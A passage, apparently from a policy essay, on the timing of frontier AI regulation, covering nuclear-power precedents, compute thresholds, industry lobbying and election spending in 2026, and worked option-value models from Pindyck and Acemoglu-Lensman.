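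The history of nuclear power in the United States fits the problem of late regulation better than that of early regulation. The early law was mostly meant to help the industry. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and capped their liability for accidents in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. Much of the tightening came in the 1970s, and more followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when utilities already had dozens of reactors under construction. The industry had by then committed to large, inflexible designs, and builders had to redesign and rebuild parts of unfinished stations while paying interest on their loans.

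It is harder to say whether governments regulated too much. Safety rules raised construction costs, but so did other factors. Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), found that "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour accounted for over half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety regulation explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation could also have contributed to the soft costs, because inspections and changing requirements create work for supervisors. But slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates would have reduced reactor orders under any safety regime.

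Critics of nuclear regulation can therefore reasonably argue that some rules cost more than they were worth, but their case that the rules came too soon is weak. Winter and Bullock add that hardly anyone would extend the argument to nuclear weapons and let private citizens buy them freely. The comparison with AI is also limited because a reactor takes years to build and then runs for decades, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. A change in the rules would probably disrupt an AI developer much less, unless it required new data centres or made a company withdraw a model its customers relied on.

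### How courts, agencies and general duties adapt

Unlike the rules in the examples so far, much law can be applied to new circumstances long after a legislature passes it. Congress banned unfair methods of competition in 1914 and added unfair or deceptive practices in 1938. The Federal Trade Commission has since used those bans against companies with poor data security, which no legislator of the 1930s had in mind. The Clean Air Act defines "air pollutant" so broadly that the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it includes greenhouse gases. In both cases Congress stated a general purpose and left officials and judges to apply it to new facts.

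The judges in the Rio case had much less room to interpret the law, because Congress had defined the devices precisely. But precision helps developers know what the law requires. A developer can check whether a training run used more than 10^26 operations, while it can learn little from "take reasonable care" about which tests to run. General duties also depend on officials and courts being willing to develop them. The Supreme Court has made this harder for American federal agencies. It ruled in 2022 that they need clear authority from Congress for decisions of major importance, and in 2024 that judges need not defer to their readings of unclear statutes.

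The European Union combines the two approaches. Its 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate models based on their capabilities. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the criteria up to date. Caputo doubts that this flexibility will make much difference in practice. Officials with limited staff need a simple way to decide which models to examine, so he expects them to rely on the threshold more than the Act's wording implies.

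California has responded to SB 53's gaps fairly quickly. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). It took a serious incident, the Hugging Face hack, to prompt this response, and the order did not itself change the statute. Even so, less than four months passed between the hack and the November announcement, which is much faster than the response to leaded petrol.

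A rule may be worth having even if it goes out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies to use. If officials learn from developers' reports which tests find real problems, that knowledge will remain useful after the legislature replaces the definition of a frontier model. The 10^26 threshold also looked sensible in 2023, when it was just above the largest known training runs. A rule that imposes little burden and covers roughly the right companies for three years can be worthwhile, provided it does not delay something better.

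A threshold that has become too high can stop working without outsiders noticing, because the companies below it have no reason to object and everyone else may assume it still covers them. Public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high, so outsiders would have placed more of the models above the threshold than belonged there. They learned otherwise because Anthropic chose to publish the information.

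## How waiting entrenches industry practice and power

A government that waits can avoid writing a definition that goes out of date within three years. But while it waits, companies build data centres, customers reorganise their work, and the industry hires lobbyists. According to Collingridge's power problem, these changes will make later control harder.

It matters whether the technology itself, the companies that sell it, or the methods those companies use to keep it safe become entrenched. A country could depend heavily on AI without depending on any particular supplier. It could also replace every leading company and still be stuck with a bad safety test.

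### Sunk investment

Big technology companies have already spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and are expected to spend another $745 billion in 2026 alone (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg count, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion, including $1.3 trillion in future lease payments. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta's is more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that have not started yet, some of which run for 30 years. The totals include some unrelated items, such as Meta's consumer hardware, and the companies do not all count commitments in the same way.

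Money already invested can increase how much people lose from a new rule, even though in principle money that nobody can recover should not affect later decisions. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of chips that will be obsolete in five years. The chips lose about $1.7 billion in value each month, so a rule that kept them idle for a month would cost the company roughly that much. The same rule would have cost $170 million if the government had passed it when the company owned a tenth as many chips. (A real company would lose less, because it could run older models on the chips while it waited.) A duty to publish a safety framework costs about the same in either case. Investment therefore makes strict rules much harder to introduce but has little effect on mild ones.

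The market value of AI companies gives more people a stake in how those companies are regulated. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Anthropic went public in November, and its first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Once pension funds and ordinary savers own such shares, a law that threatens the companies' profits also threatens these investors. But the valuations mostly reflect hopes about future profits, and they can collapse even if no law is passed.

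### Dependent customers and governments

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that AI systems used in policing, credit scoring and welfare become very hard to challenge once institutions have built them into their routines. One of their own examples suggests that this is not always true. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights, and the government stopped using it. But SyRI did one job for one government, whereas thousands of products may rely on the same general-purpose model, and withdrawing it would disrupt all of them at once.

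Good measures of this dependence are hard to find. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, puts American AI revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and notes that by some measures it has already passed $100 billion in 2026. But revenue is a poor guide to how hard customers would find it to stop buying. Many could switch to another developer's model with modest effort, but giving up AI altogether would be much harder for a firm that no longer employs the people who used to do the work.

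The US government has become a customer too. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to guide people to federal services. CAISI, the federal testing body, depends on the companies' cooperation because no statute requires them to let it test their models. Its officials may therefore hesitate to antagonise them.

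The government still has power over the companies it relies on. A testing agreement with CAISI did not protect Anthropic from the export-control directive of June 2026. Public evidence is too limited to show how often officials hold back because they need a company's products or cooperation.

### Published model weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. If researchers later discover that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, the developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies will keep working. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. That figure probably includes many repeat and automated downloads, but a developer could not recall even a few thousand copies.

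Publishing a model's weights entrenches the technology but weakens the developer's hold over users. For example, a hospital that runs a published model on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt.

Lobbying and investment make a rule harder to pass, but a late rule can still apply to everything the companies do afterwards. A late rule on releasing model weights can also cover future releases, but it can do very little about a dangerous model already in circulation, so a government that wants to prevent such a release has to act beforehand.

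### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

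The growth in lobbying spending comes mainly from the newer companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, including taxes and chip exports, but exclude lobbying in the states, where the frontier AI laws have passed.

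Lobbying costs these companies little. The $7.5 million that the three together spent on it would have covered less than two hours of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure, which averaged about $4.5 million an hour. They could afford to spend far more on lobbying if they expected a law to hurt them.

The industry put much more money into the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by early November (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

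Two rival networks spent most of this money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

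The networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, which favoured regulation, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have helped to defeat an author of the law, but it did not get an opponent of such laws into the seat.

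After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

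A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence if it mostly supports candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White argues that such groups get much of their power from legislators' fear of them, and that defeats reduce this fear. But fear is hard to measure, and a state legislator who watched a network spend $8.1 million against Bores may quietly decide to work on something other than AI.

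### How far has industry power blocked law?

Frontier AI laws became more common in American states as the industry grew, which we would not expect if entrenchment made control harder every year. The industry was much smaller when SB 1047 failed than when California, New York and Illinois enacted their laws. Illinois's governor signed the latest of these in July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Congress also declined to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

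Public opinion probably helped. AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area. Voters then rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. These votes matter more than polls because they directly threaten investment, but refusing a new data centre is much easier than closing one that already employs people and pays local taxes.

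Industry had more success in weakening the laws. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against it. Illinois, the only one of the three states that is not a major base for the leading AI companies, was also the only one to keep a requirement for outside audits. The EU has the strictest rules and also has few frontier developers of its own. This pattern fits the idea that companies have the most influence where they bring jobs and tax revenue, but there are very few cases, and the EU tends to regulate more strictly than the United States anyway.

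Federal inaction is the best evidence that industry can block a law, but it has several possible explanations. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm, yet no federal statute governs frontier AI. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed his state's law that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". But President Trump treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy, and his administration might have opposed strict rules even without lobbying. Congress is also slow to legislate on many subjects where no industry objects.

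The White House obtained a voluntary agreement instead of a statute. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Basu describes it as formalising self-regulation after a series of alarming safety failures. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future laws, so it could lead to legislation, but it also gives politicians a reason to delay it.

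The midterm results are also inconclusive. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the pro-safeguard network, so a swing against the party probably explains many of the defeats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The industry has been able to weaken state laws but not to stop states from passing them. Those laws require little of companies that can spend billions of dollars in a quarter, so they are an easy test of whether control is still possible. A much harder test would be a law that lets officials keep a frontier model off the market, which no American legislature has yet passed.

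### Can early law entrench large developers?

Some critics have the opposite worry, that large companies will welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals more. The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), claiming that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The simplest mechanism is a fixed cost. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. A law can also favour established companies by making their existing methods the standard everyone else must meet.

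Privacy law provides some evidence for the fixed-cost argument. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that a week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

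In AI, the best evidence is that OpenAI, a leading developer, has come to support the state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53 but now endorses the model that California, New York and Illinois share as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI may be trying to hold back rivals, but it could also prefer one modest standard to fifty different ones, or hope that its endorsement will head off something stricter. Public endorsements cannot show which motive matters most.

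The laws are poorly suited to holding back small rivals. The size thresholds in California and New York leave start-ups with almost nothing to comply with. Eguiluz and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act includes support for small firms, such as supervised test environments where companies that follow the agreed plan do not face fines. Leading the Future's campaign is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If state rules clearly protected the largest developers, OpenAI's president would have little reason to fund a network that wants to override them. Andreessen and Horowitz's opposition is easier to explain, because their firm invests in many smaller companies that might later cross the thresholds.

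The companies most at risk are probably those just above the revenue threshold. A developer with revenue of $600 million has the same basic duties as Google and far less money to meet them. Illinois's audits will make this worse if the few qualified auditors charge high prices or give priority to their biggest clients. The argument against early law is fairly weak when applied to a duty to publish a framework. It is strongest when applied to a licence that every developer would need before training a model, because that would be a much more serious barrier.

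### Different remedies for different kinds of entrenchment

Once society depends on the technology, the best remedy is to keep options open, as Collingridge advised. For example, a welfare agency could keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims without AI, so that officials could switch off a faulty system and still pay people. Keeping these staff costs money every year and looks wasteful until the system fails.

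When companies have become too powerful, governments can use competition law, buy from several suppliers, and hire their own experts so that they rely less on what developers tell them. Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure of political donations, a stricter separation between candidates and the groups that support them, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending. Some of these remedies conflict with safety regulation. Political power would be less concentrated among thirty frontier developers than among five, but regulators would have six times as many companies to watch.

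Entrenched safety practices are a more mixed problem. Turning a practice into law deliberately makes it hard to abandon, which is useful if the practice is good, but a weak practice could become just as hard to replace. MultiState describes the definitions, duties and enforcement methods in the three state laws as nearly identical, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. This uniformity spares companies from conflicting rules, but it may also subject them all to the same mistake. If California corrects its reporting rule to cover incidents like the Hugging Face hack, New York and Illinois may each have to pass their own correction. Legislatures could reduce this problem by writing the duty to test into the statute and letting an expert body replace the tests.

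## The value of waiting when choices cannot be undone

A government deciding when to legislate must weigh the risk of passing a law it later regrets by acting early against the risk that waiting will allow harm no later law can repair. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for environmental policy. Their central idea is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

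### Forests and widget factories

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a tract of land whose owner can preserve or develop it, now or later. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state. An owner who preserves it now can still develop it later, but development is permanent.

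Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with the example of a forest. Preserving the forest permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, perhaps for its genetic information, and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for now and farming it later is worth 140 in either case. An owner who must commit today to preserving it permanently will get 320 or 60, while one who can wait to learn how valuable it is will get 320 or 140.

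Waiting has this value only if the future is uncertain, the choice is hard to reverse and the owner will learn something in the meantime. The economist Robert Pindyck explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006) that irreversibility would not matter to someone who knew all future costs and benefits, because that person would never want to undo a decision. The OECD notes that there is nothing to gain by waiting if nobody can find out more.

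Businesses face the same problem when they invest. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), Pindyck imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the widgets are worth $1,100 on average, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. But a firm that waits a year can see the new price and build only if it has risen. It then has a 50% chance of an $850 profit next year, which is worth $386 today. The option to wait is worth the difference, $86, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

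Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed this approach in a 1994 book on investment. They compared the opportunity to invest with a call option, a contract that lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price but does not oblige them to. A firm that builds the factory uses up its option and should count the option's lost value as part of the cost.

*The value of waiting in lawmaking* (2004) applies the same reasoning to statutes. A legislature is unsure of a law's benefits, can't recover the resources spent on making the law if it turns out to be useless, and can usually postpone the decision.

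### Sunk costs and lasting damage

The early environmental work mostly supported caution because it was about development that destroys something. Pindyck's main contribution, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), was to consider that argument alongside the opposing one, that a policy can also be irreversible. If a government makes power companies install equipment to clean their emissions, and the pollution later proves harmless, nobody gets the money back. These sunk costs are a reason to wait, while lasting damage, such as that from greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, is a reason to act.

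Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a policy if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Because it ignores whether costs can be recovered or damage reversed, it is too favourable to early action when a policy has sunk costs and too unfavourable when waiting could cause lasting damage. When both apply, which error is larger depends on the policy's particular costs and benefits.

### Pindyck's example

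In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) works through a case in which the government has only two possible dates to act. An industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of harm each year it remains in the environment, and 2% of the pollution disappears each year. The government can stop the emissions permanently by spending $2 billion, which it cannot recover. It discounts future costs and benefits at 4% a year.

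Over its lifetime a ton does harm worth 20 / (0.04 + 0.02), or about $333 today, so a year's emissions do about $100 million of harm. If they continued forever, the total would be:

300,000 × 20 / (0.04 × 0.06) = $2.5 billion

Acting now therefore passes the ordinary test by $0.5 billion.

Now suppose the harm is equally likely to be $30 or $10 per ton, and the government will learn which in ten years. Stopping emissions then would be worth $3.75 billion if the harm is $30 per ton and $1.25 billion if it is $10. Since the policy costs $2 billion, a government that waited would adopt it only if the harm turned out to be $30.

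By acting early, the government pays $2 billion for certain. By waiting, it has a half chance of paying $2 billion in ten years' time. A dollar due in ten years is worth e^(−rT), or about 67 cents today, where r is the discount rate and T the delay. With K as the policy's cost, the extra cost of acting early is:

K(1 − 0.5e^(−rT)) = 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.670) = $1.330 billion

Acting early has two benefits. It prevents ten years of emissions, worth 2.5 × (1 − 0.670) = $0.824 billion. It also prevents the later pollution that a government that had waited would tolerate if the harm proved low, worth 0.5 × 1.25 × 0.670 = $0.419 billion. The total is $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

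A shorter calculation gives the same answer. Waiting offers a 50% chance of gaining $1.75 billion in ten years, which is worth $0.587 billion today, compared with $0.5 billion from acting now.

| Version of the example | Extra cost of acting early ($bn) | Benefit of acting early ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| Pollution disappears at 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act, by 0.162 |
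| Harm turns out to be $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait, by 0.506 |
| Repeal recovers 90% of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act, by 0.098 |

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. Quasi-option value, Arrow and Fisher's term, is the value of the information to a government that has already decided to wait. In this example it is about $0.25 billion, because waiting would be worth only $0.335 billion if the government learned nothing. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to wait instead of having to decide now, which here is $0.087 billion. Fisher argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that the two were equivalent, but Traeger showed in *What's the Option?* (2013) that they generally differ. The larger number could easily mislead legislators, because information can be very valuable and still not justify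 ten years of harm.

### Longer-lasting damage and wider uncertainty

When Pindyck halves the rate at which pollution disappears, acting now becomes the better choice. He attributes this to the damage being harder to reverse. But slower decay also increases the total harm from each ton, which doubles the gain from acting now under the ordinary test to $1 billion. In this example, the increase in total harm alone explains the change, because waiting would still be better by $0.087 billion if the yearly harm per ton fell just enough to keep the total at $2.5 billion.

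In *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, Pommeret and Prieur (2009) make a related criticism of Pindyck's models, saying that irreversible damage creates no option value in them. Damage creates option value when it limits what a government can do later, for example if officials later want to remove pollution but can't. In Pommeret and Prieur's own model, which includes such a limit, the result depends on what the eventual policy will cost. Society can pollute more in the meantime if the policy will be cheap, but should pollute less than a simple analysis suggests if it will be expensive. So a government with good reason to postpone a costly permanent policy may still need to be careful while it waits.

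Wider uncertainty increases the advantage of waiting, even though it makes the worst case worse. If the harm might be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the advantage grows almost sixfold. A government that waits will still adopt the policy if the news is bad. It loses ten years, but the expected harm in those years is unchanged because the average is still $20. If the news is good, it avoids spending $2 billion on a pollutant that turns out to be harmless. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle" because the possibility of good news is what makes waiting worthwhile.

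The effect can be large when uncertainty never fully goes away. In the 1998 paper, Pindyck lets the estimated harm vary at random and asks how high it should be before a government acts. With a 4% discount rate, no upward trend and typical movements of 20% a year, the expected benefits of acting must be twice the costs by his formula, or about 3.7 times the costs if the movements are 40% a year.

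### What repeal can recover

The original example assumes that none of the $2 billion cost can be recovered. Pindyck then supposes that the government can repeal the policy after ten years and recover part of the cost. If the harm proves low, repeal allows pollution that does $1.25 billion of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the government recovers more than $1.25 billion, which is 62.5% of the cost.

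If repeal recovers 90% of the cost, or $1.8 billion, it gains $0.55 billion in the low-harm case. This case has a 50% chance of occurring in ten years, so the option to repeal is worth $0.184 billion today. That raises the value of acting now from $0.5 billion to $0.684 billion, more than the $0.587 billion from waiting. Acting now and waiting have equal value when repeal recovers 75.4% of the cost.

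Once repeal recovers enough to be worthwhile, wider uncertainty no longer favours delay. With possible harms of $0 and $40 and 90% recovery, acting now still beats waiting by the same $0.098 billion, because a government that has already acted can also benefit from good news by repealing the law.

A law that is easy to repeal is therefore a better candidate for early adoption, but only if repeal saves money. If a legislature repeals a building standard after companies have paid for the buildings, that money is already spent. By contrast, repealing a duty that mainly takes up staff time would end most of its cost. Companies that expect repeal may also put off expensive investments, which Pindyck notes would increase the share of the cost that repeal can save. Delaying investments could be a problem for a safety law, though, because they might be the ones that prevent harm.

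A government can also limit its sunk costs by doing the cheap part first. In another version of the example, each further ton costs more to prevent than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is better by $68 million, but if it costs $1,000, acting now is better by $76 million. Pindyck compares one permanent cut now with one later, but a government that could make a small cut now and a bigger one later would do better than with either. With the $4,000 figure, it should prevent about 56,000 tons immediately and decide about the rest in ten years.

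### An illustration for AI safety law

The same arithmetic can apply to an AI safety statute. The figures here are invented to illustrate the reasoning, not to estimate real costs or harms.

Imagine two possible laws. One makes AI developers spend $2 billion immediately on secure testing facilities that have no other use. The other makes them pay outside testers $80 million a year, which also comes to $2 billion at a 4% discount rate if it continues forever. On today's best estimate, either law would prevent $100 million of harm a year. In two years researchers will know whether the true figure is $150 million or $50 million. (Ten years would be a very long time to wait in such a fast-moving industry.)

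Waiting is clearly better for the facilities law. Acting now is worth $500 million, while waiting gives a 50% chance of gaining $1.75 billion in two years, which is worth about $808 million today. For the law on outside testers, acting now is worth about $38 million more than waiting, because the law's benefits exceed its costs by $20 million in each of the two years and the legislature can repeal it if the harm proves low. The legislature should therefore pass the law on outside testers now and postpone the facilities law, even though the two have the same expected costs and benefits.

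The risk of lasting damage can make it better to pass the facilities law now than to wait. Suppose that without the law there is a 5% chance that a developer will publish a dangerous model's weights within two years, causing $10 billion of harm that no later law can prevent. The expected loss is about $500 million, which is more than the $308 million advantage of waiting. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be about $100 million, and the legislature should still wait.

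A duty to publish a safety framework is much more like paying the testers, except that it risks leaking secrets. A rule that forced developers to redesign their data centres would be more like the facilities law.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

In Pindyck's example, the government knows that the probability of high harm is exactly one half. If that probability rose to about 58% and the other figures stayed the same, acting now would become the better choice. Nobody can estimate the chance of serious harm from future AI models that precisely, and there may be harms nobody has thought of, which Collingridge called ignorance.

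The OECD replies that waiting may reveal the probabilities as well as the outcomes. That is true, but a legislature can't work out how long to wait without knowing when the information will arrive or how useful it will be. The option value may also matter less than ordinary estimates of harm. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but that how people valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world mattered much more.

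### Catastrophic losses

Wider uncertainty favours waiting in Pindyck's example because the low estimate falls as the high one rises. Fear of catastrophe usually raises the high estimate without lowering the low one. If the low estimate stays at $10 per ton, acting now becomes the better choice once the high estimate rises from $30 to about $36. This difference may explain why some people say uncertainty about AI is a reason to wait and others say it is a reason to hurry.

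The possibility of a catastrophe is a reason to act early only if acting makes the catastrophe less likely. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which pollution can lead to a permanent collapse. If the risk rises steeply with the amount of pollution, society should pollute less now. If the risk doesn't depend on pollution, society should pollute more, because restraint gives no protection. In a model by Tsur and Zemel, disaster occurs when pollution passes an unknown threshold, and the best policy is very cautious. An AI law needs a similar link between its requirements and the disaster it is meant to prevent. For a duty to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, that link is plausible if a bad result stops or changes the release, but much weaker if the developer can release the model anyway.

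Pindyck also warns that these models mostly assume a catastrophe instead of deriving its likelihood from evidence. A legislature can use them to work out how to respond to a given risk of disaster, but not to estimate how big that risk is.

### Learning that depends on the law

In the pollution example, the government learns the answer after ten years whether or not it acts. Legislators may not learn what AI companies know unless a law requires disclosure. If Pindyck's government learned nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth $0.335 billion, well below the $0.5 billion from acting now. *The value of waiting in lawmaking* extends its basic model to laws that produce information once they are in force, which makes early adoption more attractive. Economists have since built models of this kind for AI.

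Companies can also delay regulation by promising more information. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* models a firm that wants its regulator to wait and chooses what to find out and disclose. The regulator is more willing to wait when it expects more news, so the firm benefits from always having another result pending. A legislature that postpones a law to learn more should therefore decide what evidence it needs, and preferably get it from someone who doesn't gain from the delay.

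### Whether a later legislature can act

Pindyck's example assumes that a government that waits will adopt the policy if the harm proves high. It might not, if the industry has become too powerful or the legislature is deadlocked. Waiting is worth $0.587 billion multiplied by the chance that the government acts when the harm proves high, so it is better than acting now only if that chance is above about 85%. In the illustration with the $2 billion testing facilities, where the government learns after two years whether the harm is high, the chance has to be above about 62%.

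The same doubt applies to repeal. If a repeal would recover 90% of the cost, acting early is better only if there is at least a 47% chance that the legislature would repeal the policy if the harm proved low. Pindyck observes that adopting a policy and changing an existing one are both politically difficult.

Developers' lobbying probably makes it easier to repeal a costly AI law than to pass a strict one late. This favours acting early on measures whose costs end when the law is repealed. The argument is much weaker for measures that require companies to spend large sums they couldn't recover after repeal.

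## Economic models of regulating AI while learning about its risks

In Pindyck's pollution example, the government learns the true harm after ten years, whatever it does in the meantime. Economists who model AI regulation disagree about whether people will learn about AI's risks regardless of policy. In some models, people learn about AI's dangers as time passes and researchers keep working (learning by waiting). In others, they learn only by developing or using the technology (learning by doing), so delaying AI also delays learning about its dangers. Much of the disagreement about whether to slow AI down comes from these different assumptions about learning.

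### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which counts as a disaster in the model. A disaster damages only the sectors using the new technology, some of which cannot switch back to the old one.

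Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability of an eventual disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which one would arrive, the belief changes at the rate:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so if a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

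A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain now exceeds the loss it should expect from a disaster. In the example, where both technologies suit every sector equally well, the rule is:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are yearly output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The damage in a sector is δ times its output with the new technology, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back to the old technology. So μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector, and the expression in square brackets is what a trapped sector loses. Acemoglu and Lensman set η at 0.5, which makes this chance 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year at the start.

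They assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, that the old technology improves by 2% a year, and that the discount rate is 4%. Sectors with little to lose switch first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Their formula gives the following path:

| Years without a disaster | Probability of an eventual disaster | Sectors using the new technology (2.6% growth) | Sectors using it (3.8% growth) |
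|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Although it seems paradoxical, society should take longer to adopt a better technology because damage grows with the technology's capabilities. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

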